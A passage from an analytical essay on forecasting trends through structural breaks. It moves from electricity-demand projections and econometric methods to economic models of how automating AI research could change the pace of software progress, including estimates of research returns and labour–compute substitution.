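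The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), an industry body, began publishing yearly projections of electricity demand in 1974. *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future* (Nelson, Peck and Uhler, 1989) describes how these proved too high and how the projected growth rate fell each year. On a chart, each new projection rises less steeply than the one before, so together they look like an open fan. The table shows some of the ten-year growth forecasts reported in *Analysis Examines Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand*, a brief from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL).

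| Year of forecast | Forecast growth, % a year |
|---|---|
| 1977 | 5.7 |
| 1979 | 4.7 |
| 1981 | 3.4 |
| 1983 | 2.8 |
| 1985 | 2.2 |
| 1987 | 2.1 |
| 1989 | 1.9 |
| 1992 | 2.0 |

According to NREL, some utility forecasters in the late 1970s expected demand to grow about 6% a year over the next decade, but it grew about half that fast. Growth of 5.7% a year raises demand by 74% in ten years, while growth of 3% a year raises it by 34%. A utility that built enough power plants for the higher forecast would have had about 30% more capacity than it needed.

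The utilities eventually cut their forecasts slightly too far, and raised them a little once demand began to exceed them. Utility Dive, a trade publication, cites government figures that put actual growth in demand at 2% to 3% a year in the 1980s and 1990s, and below 1% later.

Noise alone probably doesn't explain why the forecasts took until 1982 to come down to 3%. Suppose average growth fell from 7% to 3% all at once, with yearly growth varying by about 2 points around its average. The earlier formula for detection delay implies that a forecaster who knew the size of the drop would have needed about a year and a half to reach odds of 20 to 1 that it had happened.

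It was harder to tell whether the drop would last. National Economic Research Associates' *NERC summary load forecasts* suggests that the industry didn't foresee the economic slowdown, and that forecasters either expected high electricity prices to be temporary or underestimated how strongly customers would respond to them. NREL also cites new efficiency standards, utilities' incentives to save energy, and factories that began to generate their own power. Past demand figures contained little information about how long any of these would last.

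### Correcting for recent errors

If most forecast error comes from an outdated average, a forecaster can rely less on that average. The simplest way is intercept correction, which adds the latest forecast error to the next forecast. The forecasters whom Lucas praised used a version of it.

Suppose a model's forecasts are too low by b on average after a break. Last year's error was b + eₜ, and without a correction next year's will be b + eₜ₊₁. Adding last year's error to the forecast leaves an error of

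eₜ₊₁ − eₜ

The correction removes the bias b but adds last year's noise to the forecast, so the variance of the error is twice the normal noise variance. The correction improves accuracy only if b is larger than the standard deviation of the noise.

Differencing removes the average from the model altogether. The forecaster predicts next year's growth as

gₜ + ρ(gₜ − gₜ₋₁)

which doesn't contain μ. In this model the result is identical to correcting by the latest error, so it has the same benefit and the same cost.

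A forecaster who can't tell whether the average has shifted can also take the mean of the original and corrected forecasts. The table shows the typical error (the root mean square), in doublings a year, for forecasts one year ahead, with ρ = 0.3 and noise of 0.25. For the two shifts, it covers forecasts from the second year of the new regime on.

| Method | No shift | Average growth up by 0.4 | Average growth up by 1.0 |
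|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| Corrected by latest error | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Mean of the two | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.45 |

When nothing has changed, the full correction makes the typical error about 40% larger. For the smaller shift, the average of the two forecasts is more accurate than either, because it halves the bias and adds less noise than the full correction. For the larger shift, the average is less accurate than the full correction, because half of it still comes from a badly outdated model.

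When a forecaster corrects a forecast to match recent data, any chance deviation in that data causes a larger error at longer range. Suppose last year's growth was off its usual rate by a quarter of a doubling, and such deviations don't carry over into later years. Extending last year's rate for three years would then produce an error of three quarters of a doubling.

### How much old data to keep

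After a break, the new regime provides only a few observations at first, and an average of two or three figures is unreliable. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that the best forecast may therefore use some data from before the break. Old data bias the estimate towards the old regime, but they also reduce its variance.

Suppose growth rose two years ago and the forecaster wants to estimate its new average. If they use n years from after the break and k from before it, the expected squared error of the estimate is

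k²δ²/(n + k)² + σ²/(n + k)

where δ is the size of the rise and σ the standard deviation of the noise. The bias accounts for the first part and the noise for the second. With n = 2 and σ = 0.25, the typical errors in doublings a year are as follows.

| Old years included | Rise of 0.1 | Rise of 0.2 | Rise of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
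| 5 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.34 |

All ten old years improve the estimate if the rise is 0.1, but even one makes it worse if the rise is 0.4. *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks* finds that in models where each value depends on earlier ones, the best window also depends on whether the break makes shocks more or less persistent.

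Choosing a window this way requires knowing the size of the break, which is hard to estimate so soon. With two years of data after the break and ten before it, the estimated rise has a standard error of 0.19 doublings, so a true rise of 0.2 could easily look like zero or 0.4. Forecasters can instead average the estimates from several windows. An average over windows of the last 2, 5 and 12 years captures about half of the rise, whatever its size. This is seldom the best possible estimate, but it avoids the worst ones in the table.

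### Regimes that can return

James Hamilton's Markov-switching model, from the late 1980s, is designed for series that seem to switch between a few regimes, as economies do between expansion and recession. The forecaster estimates the parameters of each regime and the probability of moving from one to another. Forecasters can't observe the current regime directly, so the model estimates the probability that the series is in each regime and updates it with every new figure.

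Suppose a quantity grows by 1.0 doublings a year in a slow regime and 1.4 in a fast one, with a noise standard deviation of 0.25 and a 10% chance of switching regimes each year. The forecaster starts the year with a 10% probability on the fast regime, and growth turns out to be 1.7. Growth of 1.7 is about 25 times as likely in the fast regime as in the slow one, so the probability of the fast regime rises to 73%. After allowing for another switch, the probability for next year is 69%, and the growth forecast is 1.27 doublings.

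The model reacts strongly to a single figure because it already has estimates for fast growth. But if growth moves to 2.0, a rate absent from the data used to estimate the model, the probability of the fast regime soon approaches 100%. The forecast then stays near 1.36 (90% of 1.4 plus 10% of 1.0) until the forecaster re-estimates the model with a new regime.

Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2004), in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, describe a trade-off in assuming that regimes recur. The assumption makes estimates more precise if it is true, because there are fewer parameters to estimate, but if it is false, the estimates will be wrong however much data the forecaster collects.

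### Allowing for breaks still to come

Pesaran and colleagues built a model in which each break can start a regime with new parameters. It treats the parameters of past regimes as draws from a common distribution and estimates that distribution's centre and spread. If past regimes were similar, the next one will probably resemble them. If they varied widely, the forecast after a break has to be much less certain. The model also estimates the chance of a break in any month from the lengths of past regimes.

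The final forecast is a weighted average of one forecast that assumes the current regime continues and others that assume one or more breaks at each possible date. The weight on the current regime falls as the horizon lengthens, since there is more time for a break to occur.

Pesaran and colleagues tested the model on the three-month US Treasury bill rate. They estimated the model on monthly data from 1947 to 1997, found six breaks, and forecast the next 60 months from December 1997. These are the typical errors in percentage points.

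| Method | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Model with future breaks | 1.36 |
| All past data, no breaks | 2.06 |
| Last five years only | 2.00 |
| Older data given less weight | 2.04 |

The rate dropped sharply after 2000. In about two thirds of the months of 2001 and 2002, it was in the outer 10% of the range predicted by a version of the model without future breaks. It was never that far out in the range predicted by the version that allowed for such breaks. The result is encouraging, but all 60 forecasts started from the same month, so the test covers one episode in one series.

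### How much adapting has helped

In *Evidence on Structural Instability in Macroeconomic Time Series Relations*, Stock and Watson (1994) used 76 monthly US series from 1959 to 1993 to test the stability of all 5,700 models that use one series to help forecast another. One test, with a false alarm rate of 10%, rejected stable parameters in more than 70% of the pairs. Another test, which searched for a single break at an unknown date, rejected them in about 60%.

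Models that adapt quickly did not have the advantage that so much instability would suggest. Stock and Watson compared sixteen forecasting models on data from 1979 onwards. Some kept their original parameters, some re-estimated them each month on all the data so far, some used only the last 10 or 20 years, and some let the parameters drift. In 57% of the pairs of series, the most accurate forecast came from a model with fixed parameters or one re-estimated on all past data. Models with drifting parameters that used both series were the most accurate in only 10% of pairs, usually by a small margin.

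Re-estimating a model each month was still worthwhile as protection against large errors. Among models that used only a series' own past, keeping the model fixed lowered squared error by at most 4% relative to re-estimating it, and raised it by as much as 16%. Models that adapted faster were generally no more accurate than re-estimated ones, and they protected less well against the worst failures.

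Hendry's ranking offers an explanation. The tests most sensitive to shifts in the average rarely found any, so Stock and Watson concluded that intercept shifts were not a major feature of their data. Most of the instability was in other coefficients, where it harms forecasts less. They also forecast only one month ahead, and a change of trend that ruins a five-year forecast may barely affect next month's. Their results are therefore a reason not to adapt to every sign of instability, but they offer little guidance on handling a large change in a long-run trend.

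Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, described earlier, cover longer horizons. Their formula shows how the typical error grows, here in multiples of one year's noise.

| Years ahead | Using 5 past changes | Using 16 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 7.2 |

Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors were about 1.4 times as large as they would have been if each year's change were independent of the last, because unusually good or bad years tended to come in runs. They tried windows of between 4 and 16 past changes, and the longest gave the most accurate forecasts. If the trends had often broken, including older data should have made the forecasts worse. For technologies like the ones they studied, a forecaster who discards old data to guard against breaks will probably lose accuracy.

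The choice of sample may make the method look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no significant improvement over the whole period, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which technologies to drop. Farmer and Lafond report that their main results don't depend much on which data they include, but there was some evidence that progress was slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years.

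Their data also suggest that the yearly noise assumed in the examples above, 0.25 of a doubling, is somewhat low. It was between about 0.35 and 0.55 for transistors, memory chips, hard drives and laser diodes.

### A target three years away

A forecaster can include the risk of a structural break with a simple model. Suppose a target is three years away at the current pace, and there is a 25% chance each year that the pace permanently doubles. If the pace doubles after t years, the remaining 3 − t years of progress take half as long, so the target arrives after (3 + t)/2 years.

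| When the pace doubles | Probability | Target reached after |
|---|---|---|
| In the first year | 25% | 1.5 to 2 years |
| In the second year | 19% | 2 to 2.5 years |
| In the third year | 14% | 2.5 to 3 years |
| Not before the target | 42% | 3 years |

The median arrival time is 2.7 years and the average is 2.5. The straight-line forecast of three years is still the most likely single date, but it is also the latest possible one if there is no noise or slowdown. If the old pace is one doubling a year, noise of a quarter of a doubling spreads the three-year date by about five months in either direction, before allowing for error in the estimated pace.

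A break can also slow growth, as the electricity case shows. Suppose half of the breaks halve the pace instead of doubling it. If the pace halves in the first year, the target is reached after five to six years. The average arrival time is then 3.2 years, later than the straight-line forecast, because halving the pace adds more time than doubling it saves.

The 25% figure would be hard to check against the past, because even with that yearly chance, ten years would pass without a break about 6% of the time. The size of the break is a bigger problem. In the next table, the chance of an acceleration stays at 25%, there are no slowdowns, and only the size of the speedup changes.

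| New pace | 10% chance by | 25% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the old | 1.7 years | 2.0 years | 2.7 years |
| 4 times the old | 1.0 years | 1.5 years | 2.6 years |
| 10 times the old | 0.6 years | 1.2 years | 2.5 years |

The median hardly changes, because it depends mostly on when the break comes, but the early dates change a great deal, and they matter most to people who have to prepare. None of the methods above can estimate the size of a break that has never happened before. Intercept correction adjusts a forecast only after errors have begun, and Pesaran and colleagues needed earlier breaks to estimate how large the next one might be. If AI systems took over AI research for the first time, forecasters would have to estimate the size of the change from how that research works.

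## How automating AI research would change the process behind the trends

Most economic models of AI progress build on Charles Jones's 1995 equation for how research produces new technology. A forecaster can use it to work out how much of a past trend came from hiring more researchers, and what would happen to the trend if AI systems replaced them.

### The idea-production equation

Let A be the quality of AI software. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, measure it as algorithmic efficiency, so halving the compute needed for a given capability doubles A. In suitable units, the growth rate of A is

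S^λ × A^(−β)

where S is research effort. (This λ has nothing to do with the policy parameters in Lucas's notation.)

The exponent λ describes how much extra research effort speeds up software improvement. If λ is 1, doubling the effort makes software improve twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, doubling it makes software improve only 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate unless research effort increases.

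Now suppose that companies keep hiring, so that S grows at a steady rate s. More effort pushes the growth rate of A up, while greater difficulty pushes it down. The two cancel when A grows at the rate

λs/β

A's growth rate settles at λs/β, which appears as a straight line with that slope on a log plot. If A grows faster than this for a while, difficulty outpaces effort and growth slows, and if A grows more slowly, growth picks up. Anyone who extends the line assumes that λ and β will stay the same and that S will keep growing at the rate s.

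### When AI does all the research

Suppose that AI systems take over all the research while the number of chips stays fixed. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. In the simplest case, S is then proportional to A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to

A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, each improvement speeds up the next, so growth accelerates. If λ is smaller, improvements get harder to find faster than AI researchers multiply, so growth fades. I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues point out that it might not if returns to research diminish.

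Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, make the same comparison and conclude that the feedback is probably strong enough for growth to accelerate. Davidson has also expressed the test as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. On a steady trend, this number is λ/β, so growth would accelerate after automation if it is more than one.

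The past trend in A isn't enough to answer this question. Imagine two worlds in which software has doubled every year for a decade, with λ equal to 1 in both. In the easy world, β is 0.75 and research effort has grown by 0.75 doublings a year. In the hard world, β is 1.25 and effort has grown by 1.25 doublings a year. AI systems then take over the research, starting with the same total effort as the people they replace. The table shows how many times software has doubled since the takeover.

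| Years after automation | Old trend | Easy world | Hard world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 4 | 6.8 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 11.6 | 3.6 |

After five years, software is about 3,100 times better than at the start in the easy world and 12 times better in the hard one. The formula for the easy world reaches infinity before the end of the sixth year, so something outside the formula would have to limit growth. Forecasters could use data on research effort to tell the two worlds apart in advance, but the data are rough. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that headcount at leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year. That is 1.0 to 1.6 doublings, a range wider than the gap between the two worlds.

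Even after automation, the two worlds look much alike for the first year. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same point with a "reproduction number", which is above one when improvements amplify one another from one development cycle to the next. AI research could pass that threshold before any acceleration becomes visible, and progress could be rapid even if research never passes it.

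Progress could be rapid without being self-amplifying, because AI systems may supply more research effort than the people they replace. Eth and Davidson expect companies to be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. If research effort jumped tenfold in the hard world, software would at first double ten times a year. Growth would take about five years to fall back to its old rate, and by then software would have doubled 13 times instead of five. A forecast based on the old trend would be far too low, even though growth had been slowing since the jump.

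In the easy world, the formula assumes that every improvement feeds back into research at once. In practice, a company may need months to train a new model. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a deliberately naive example of instant feedback in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). If human engineers double computer speeds every 18 months, engineers who ran on those computers would need 18 months for the first doubling, 9 for the next and 4.5 for the one after, and speeds would become infinite after 36 months. But if no doubling could take less than three months, the fourth would be complete after 34.5 months, and speeds would then double every three months. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the time each round of feedback takes rapidly approaches zero, although growth can still be faster than exponential.

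### Automating part of the work

So far, AI systems do only part of the research. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, notes that Anthropic's published figures show AI collaborating on or leading more than 90% of the company's research tasks, but completing none of them autonomously.

Suppose a research project takes people 100 hours, and AI then does 50 of those hours' work instantly. People can finish the project in 50 hours, so the same staff can complete twice as many projects. Improving the AI at its half of the work can't raise the speedup above 2, because people still have to do the other half. The limit is 5 if AI does 80% of the work, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%. In the first example, if people have to spend 10 hours checking the AI's work, the project takes them 60 hours and the speedup falls from 2 to about 1.7.

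These limits depend on every project keeping the same mix of tasks. A company might instead shift towards research that uses more of what AI does well, such as testing thousands of small code changes rather than a few carefully chosen ideas. If extra automated work can partly replace human work, output can more than double. For example, if output rose with the square root of the work done in the automated half, a hundredfold increase in that work would raise output tenfold.

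Scarce compute lowers the gain, because researchers also need chips for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If a company divides its budget efficiently, 1% more labour should then raise total research effort by about a third of a percent. Doubling labour would raise it by 26%, provided the one-third share stayed constant. If labour couldn't replace compute at all and compute was already the bottleneck, doubling labour wouldn't increase research effort.

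Cunningham and colleagues say the evidence on how far labour can replace compute is inconclusive. Eth and Davidson accept that limited compute would slow research, but note that better algorithms have reduced the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed number of chips could run more experiments over time.

A single step of automation would permanently raise the trend's level but only temporarily raise its slope. Suppose λ and β are both 1, research effort has been doubling every year, and automation suddenly doubles it again. Software growth jumps from one doubling a year to two, but falls to 1.33 after a year and 1.14 after two, because the faster progress uses up the easier improvements. Software ends up twice as good as it would have been on the old trend, and then grows at the old rate.

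Growth will stay faster only if automation keeps advancing. If the share of work left to people halved every year, from 50% to 25% to 12.5%, research labour would gain an extra doubling each year. Without a compute bottleneck, software growth would settle at two doublings a year for as long as the halving continued.

Paul Christiano argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that AI systems that are mediocre at improving AI will come before systems that are very good at it. Anthropic's account of its own work in *When AI builds itself* is consistent with this. Its staff wrote their own code until 2023, then used chatbots for short snippets, and from 2025 used agents that could write and edit whole files. A handover like this would change the trend gradually over several years, so a test for a single break date might give a misleading answer.

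Automation may also advance unevenly, which Cunningham and colleagues expect to produce "growth spurts". Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each using half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's compute to zero, overall efficiency would only double. Some components also have a limit on how much they can improve. Code that uses 50% of a chip's capacity, for example, can improve at most twofold. A growth spurt would look like the start of an acceleration, but it would end unless AI also sped up the other parts.

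### Feedback already in the trend

Machines have helped to improve machines for decades, as Naam argued in 2010 using the example of the chipmaker Intel. Intel designs chips on computers, and faster chips let it run better simulations and hand more of the design work to software. Yet its growth had slowed over time. Vinding quotes Naam in *When Machines Improve Machines* and adds that the newest tools have always helped to build the next ones. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) notes that developers have also used AI in AI design for years. There is a financial loop as well, because AI companies spend the revenue from their models on more chips.

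If past trends already contain this feedback, the continued use of AI in research is not by itself a reason to expect a break. The equation can be extended to include it. Suppose research effort is the number of researchers, growing at the rate s, multiplied by A^φ. The exponent φ measures how strongly better software raises each researcher's output. The trend is still a straight line, as long as λφ is less than β, but its slope is now

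λs/(β − λφ)

The table shows the slope that growth eventually settles at if λ and β are 1 and the number of researchers doubles every year.

| Strength of feedback, φ | Software growth, doublings a year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 |
| 1 | keeps rising |

With φ at 0.2, AI has contributed to its own progress all along and the trend line has stayed straight, so Naam and Vinding are right that feedback can continue for decades without an explosion. But the trend will break if φ rises, and the same increase has a larger effect when φ is already high. Going from 0.2 to 0.5 raises the slope by 60%, while going from 0.5 to 0.8 raises it by 150%.

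Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback has been getting stronger. They write that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. But φ could also fall if AI becomes very good at half the tasks and can't do the rest, because further improvements to its half would then add little. Cunningham and colleagues judge that the loop is still too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself. Naam agrees, but thinks it falls much further short than they do.

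Past tools changed what researchers could do but did not replace them. Yudkowsky observes that brains of essentially the same design have carried out all technological progress so far. The historical record therefore provides a good deal of evidence about low values of φ but very little about full automation.

Vinding's other argument is harder to answer. He writes that even with a million times as many agents writing software, other bottlenecks would soon appear, such as hardware production and energy. He concludes that an intelligence explosion is possible only if the whole economy can also grow explosively. Eth and Davidson's case for a software explosion depends on the claim that better algorithms can get enough out of a fixed stock of chips to avoid those limits.

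### Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and Hanson

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* already makes the comparison with Lucas, in a section called "The Outside View versus the Lucas Critique" that describes his exchange with the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil had drawn a chart in which Moore's law continued unchanged past the point where a $1,000 computer was a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Yudkowsky asked whether it made sense to extend a trend produced by human engineers into a time when minds that powerful existed. Kurzweil replied that superintelligence would keep the trend going, and suggested that making better chips might get harder at the same rate as the designers got smarter.

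Yudkowsky thinks the pace of Moore's law depends on the engineers and on how hard the problems are, so faster engineers should produce a faster trend. Kurzweil's reply would hold only if difficulty rose by just the right amount at just the right time. In the equation, software would stay on its old trend line only if AI researchers' effort happened to grow at the same rate s as human effort had, which the equation allows but does not make likely.

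The economist Robin Hanson defended the outside view, which means comparing a case with similar past cases instead of reasoning from its details. He argued that new theories are easy to invent, so people should test them where they have plenty of data before using them where they have little. But he didn't expect the current trend to continue. He counted perhaps four past transitions to faster growth (animal brains, humans, farming and industry) and inferred that another was possibly overdue. He expected the economy to double every week to month after that transition.

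His approach resembles the interest-rate model of Pesaran and colleagues, which estimates the next regime from earlier ones. But four transitions give little evidence of how large a fifth would be, and Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could know the new doubling time so precisely. He also objected that people who take the outside view choose different comparisons. Kurzweil compared AI with Moore's law, while Hanson compared it with farming and industry.

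Yudkowsky conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data and that his own gave only vague, qualitative predictions. The mixed record of policy-invariant models in economics supports Hanson's caution. So Yudkowsky had good reason to expect a break, but no reliable estimate of its size.

### How close the analogy with Lucas is

In Lucas's examples, the coefficient that links spending to income depends on government policy, so an economist can't assume it will hold under a new policy. Similarly, the slope of a trend in AI software depends on who does the research. Past data come from a period when people did most of the research, so they give the slope only for those conditions.

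In the Lucas critique, households and firms change their behaviour because their expectations change. When AI takes over research, the main change is instead in an input to production, so software can improve faster without any shift in expectations.

Haavelmo's account of autonomy is a closer match. The software trend comes from one relation that gives the growth of A for a given amount of research effort and a second that describes where that effort comes from. Automation changes the second relation, so that effort rises with A instead of growing at the rate s. The trend's slope then changes even if the first relation, the idea-production equation, stays the same, including λ and β. In the same way, changing one part of Haavelmo's car would alter the link between pedal and speed.

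People may react to a new tax before it takes effect, but announcing that AI will do the research next year doesn't directly improve this year's software. Surveys of expectations are therefore less useful here than in Lucas's case. To spot the change early, forecasters need records of which tasks AI completes without help, how much compute it uses for research, and how much human work remains.

Haavelmo's argument also applies to the equation. Many copies of one AI model may produce similar ideas and duplicate one another's work more than human researchers do, which would lower λ. Automation would then change a supposedly structural parameter as well as the source of research effort.

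### How laboratories and governments respond

Some responses to AI progress are much closer to what Lucas described, because they are decisions that depend on what people observe or expect. For example, researchers choose which benchmarks to work on. According to Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, when researchers find that current techniques can make progress on a new test, they "go all in on it". Scores then rise quickly, partly because researchers have focused on that test. The relation between scores and general ability that a forecaster learned from older benchmarks may not hold for the new one.

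Companies also move compute to where they expect it to be most useful. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues read this as a sign that AI has become much more valuable for research. Lucas's firms similarly based their equipment purchases on how long they expected a tax credit to last. If OpenAI expects AI systems to get better at research quickly, it has a reason to spend more on them early, and research effort may start to change before automation is complete.

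Companies may also slow down on purpose. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes proposals for "pacing the frontier", which would slow the trend in AI progress through government policy and the laboratories' own decisions, usually to give AI safety research time to catch up.

A company that accepts this reasoning would deliberately slow down more as progress speeds up, or as it begins to expect a speedup. Data from years without such a policy can't show how much the company would slow down. Lucas faced the same problem with data from a single policy regime.

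A short pause would hardly show in the data. If software doubles every year, losing two weeks reduces progress by about 0.04 of a doubling, far less than normal yearly noise. A company that regularly paused for three months a year would slow its trend by about a quarter, unless other work made up for it.

Governments might slow progress much more. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports that about 1,337 people, including senior staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have asked the US government to help pace AI progress. As a rough illustration, Noahpinion suggests that halving the speed of progress might delay an intelligence explosion from 2032 to 2037. A forecast of rapid acceleration could therefore help prevent the acceleration it predicts. If progress then stayed on its old trend, that wouldn't show that the feedback from automated research had been weak.

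## Whether models of AI research have stable parameters

A forecaster who expects automation to break a trend can model the research process instead of extrapolating. But researchers have estimated the parameters of such models almost entirely from research done by people. Like the deep parameters in economics, these may change with the regime. The three that matter most are the return to research effort, how far labour can replace compute, and the rate of algorithmic progress.

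### The return to research effort

The return to research is the ratio λ/β from the idea-production equation. If AI did all the research, progress would accelerate only with a return above one.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, estimated the return for five kinds of software. The ranges below are 90% intervals.

| Software | Return to research |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 (central estimate) |
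| Computer vision | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 0.25 to 3.10 |

Chess has the best data, and its central estimate is below one. Only the range for SAT solvers lies entirely above one. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of automation and the economy, uses a return of 1.25 based on this work, but treats β as uncertain by roughly a factor of ten, which is enough to put the return on either side of one.

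A common shortcut for estimating the return to research effort, λ/β, is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues show that this gives the correct value only when software efficiency grows at a steady rate. In the earlier example of a sudden burst of automation, with λ and β both 1, software efficiency doubles 1.58 times over the following year while effort doubles once. The shortcut then gives a return of about 1.6 instead of the true value of 1. It therefore fails when automation disturbs the trend, which is when forecasters most need it. Erdil and colleagues think the shortcut substantially overestimates the return even for chess.

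The return may also change. *Athanor* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents run experiments on post-training, the stage that refines a model after its initial training. Once the system had removed most practical obstacles, the clearest remaining limit was that the agents' ideas lacked diversity. If larger groups of agents have the same problem, adding agents will yield less than adding people did, and a λ estimated from human research will be too high. More capable models might have more varied ideas, and λ would then change again.

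### Whether labour can replace compute

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above one, labour and compute are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a shortage of chips. If σ is below one, they are complements, and a fixed stock of chips limits how far research effort can rise. The table shows the factor by which research effort would grow if a company added only labour, assuming labour and compute start with equal weight.

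| σ | Labour doubled | Labour × 100 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 35 | no ceiling |
| 1 | 1.41 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 0.89 | 1.40 | 7 | about 300 |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 6 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers an elasticity of substitution of 0.83 between compute and cognitive labor. It also quotes Epoch AI's remark that it knew of no good estimate of how strongly these inputs complement each other.

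Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, then tried to estimate σ from wages, headcounts, compute prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. As chips became cheaper relative to wages, the companies used more compute per employee. From the strength of that response, they estimated σ at 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes.

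But larger models may need larger experiments, so in a second version Whitfill and Wu replaced raw compute with the number of frontier-scale experiments a company could run. This gave an estimate of −0.10 for σ. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

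The two versions disagree because they imply opposite changes in relative prices. Suppose wages double, the price of compute falls by three quarters, and companies spend a growing share of their budgets on compute. Labour has become more expensive relative to compute, and companies have shifted their spending towards compute, as they would if it were a good substitute for labour. But if frontier models also come to need 100 times as much compute, a frontier-scale experiment costs 25 times as much as before. Experiments have then become more expensive relative to labour, yet companies spend a growing share of their budgets on them, as they would if labour couldn't replace them.

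Neither version is clearly right. Adding the size of frontier training runs to the regression completely changed the estimate, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the correct input. The version with experiments has weaker data, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute and assumed it was always a third of training compute. That assumption keeps the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the resulting estimate could be badly wrong.

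Even the evidence for substitution is fragile. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their robustness checks as qualitatively similar, but when they calculated compute prices differently, the estimate based on raw compute fell from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. That changes the estimate from one that implies substitutes to one that implies complements and, in the table, from no ceiling to a ceiling of about 300.

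Even a precise estimate might not hold once AI automates research. The data come from years when labour was becoming more expensive relative to compute, and Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI did none of the research. Automation would instead make research labour abundant, possibly far beyond anything in the sample. Applying the estimate to those conditions would be the kind of extrapolation that Sims warned about.

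AI researchers might also learn more than people do from small experiments, which would make frontier-scale runs less necessary. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* argues that the largest past advances couldn't simply be scaled up from small versions. A reply to the article says researchers found three of those advances, including the transformer (the design behind most language models), in runs about ten million times smaller than frontier training.

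### The rate of algorithmic progress

Because nobody observes algorithmic progress directly, researchers estimate how much of the rise in capability came from extra compute and attribute the rest to better algorithms. To isolate the effect of compute, Ho and colleagues used the three LLaMA generations mentioned earlier, each trained with a single recipe.

On average, capability rose by 0.168 for each unit increase in the logarithm of compute, and the algorithmic quality of frontier models rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. Modest errors in the compute slope, 0.168, have large effects on this estimate because the slope is in the denominator of the exponent. Across the three generations, with statistical error included, the estimated yearly factor ranges from 1 to 50. The highest estimates come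 from LLaMA 3.1. Ho and colleagues distrust its slope but had no strong reason to exclude it.

They also assumed that algorithms improve equally fast at every scale, because they had too little data to test this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that the gains depend on scale. For example, replacing an older type of neural network with the transformer saved proportionally more compute in large training runs than in small ones. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the results imply progress in pretraining (a model's initial training) of about 2.5 times a year at the frontier but only 1.5 times at small scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had found this kind of effect negligible.

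If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the measured rate partly reflects how fast companies have added compute. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

C = min(A, T) × T

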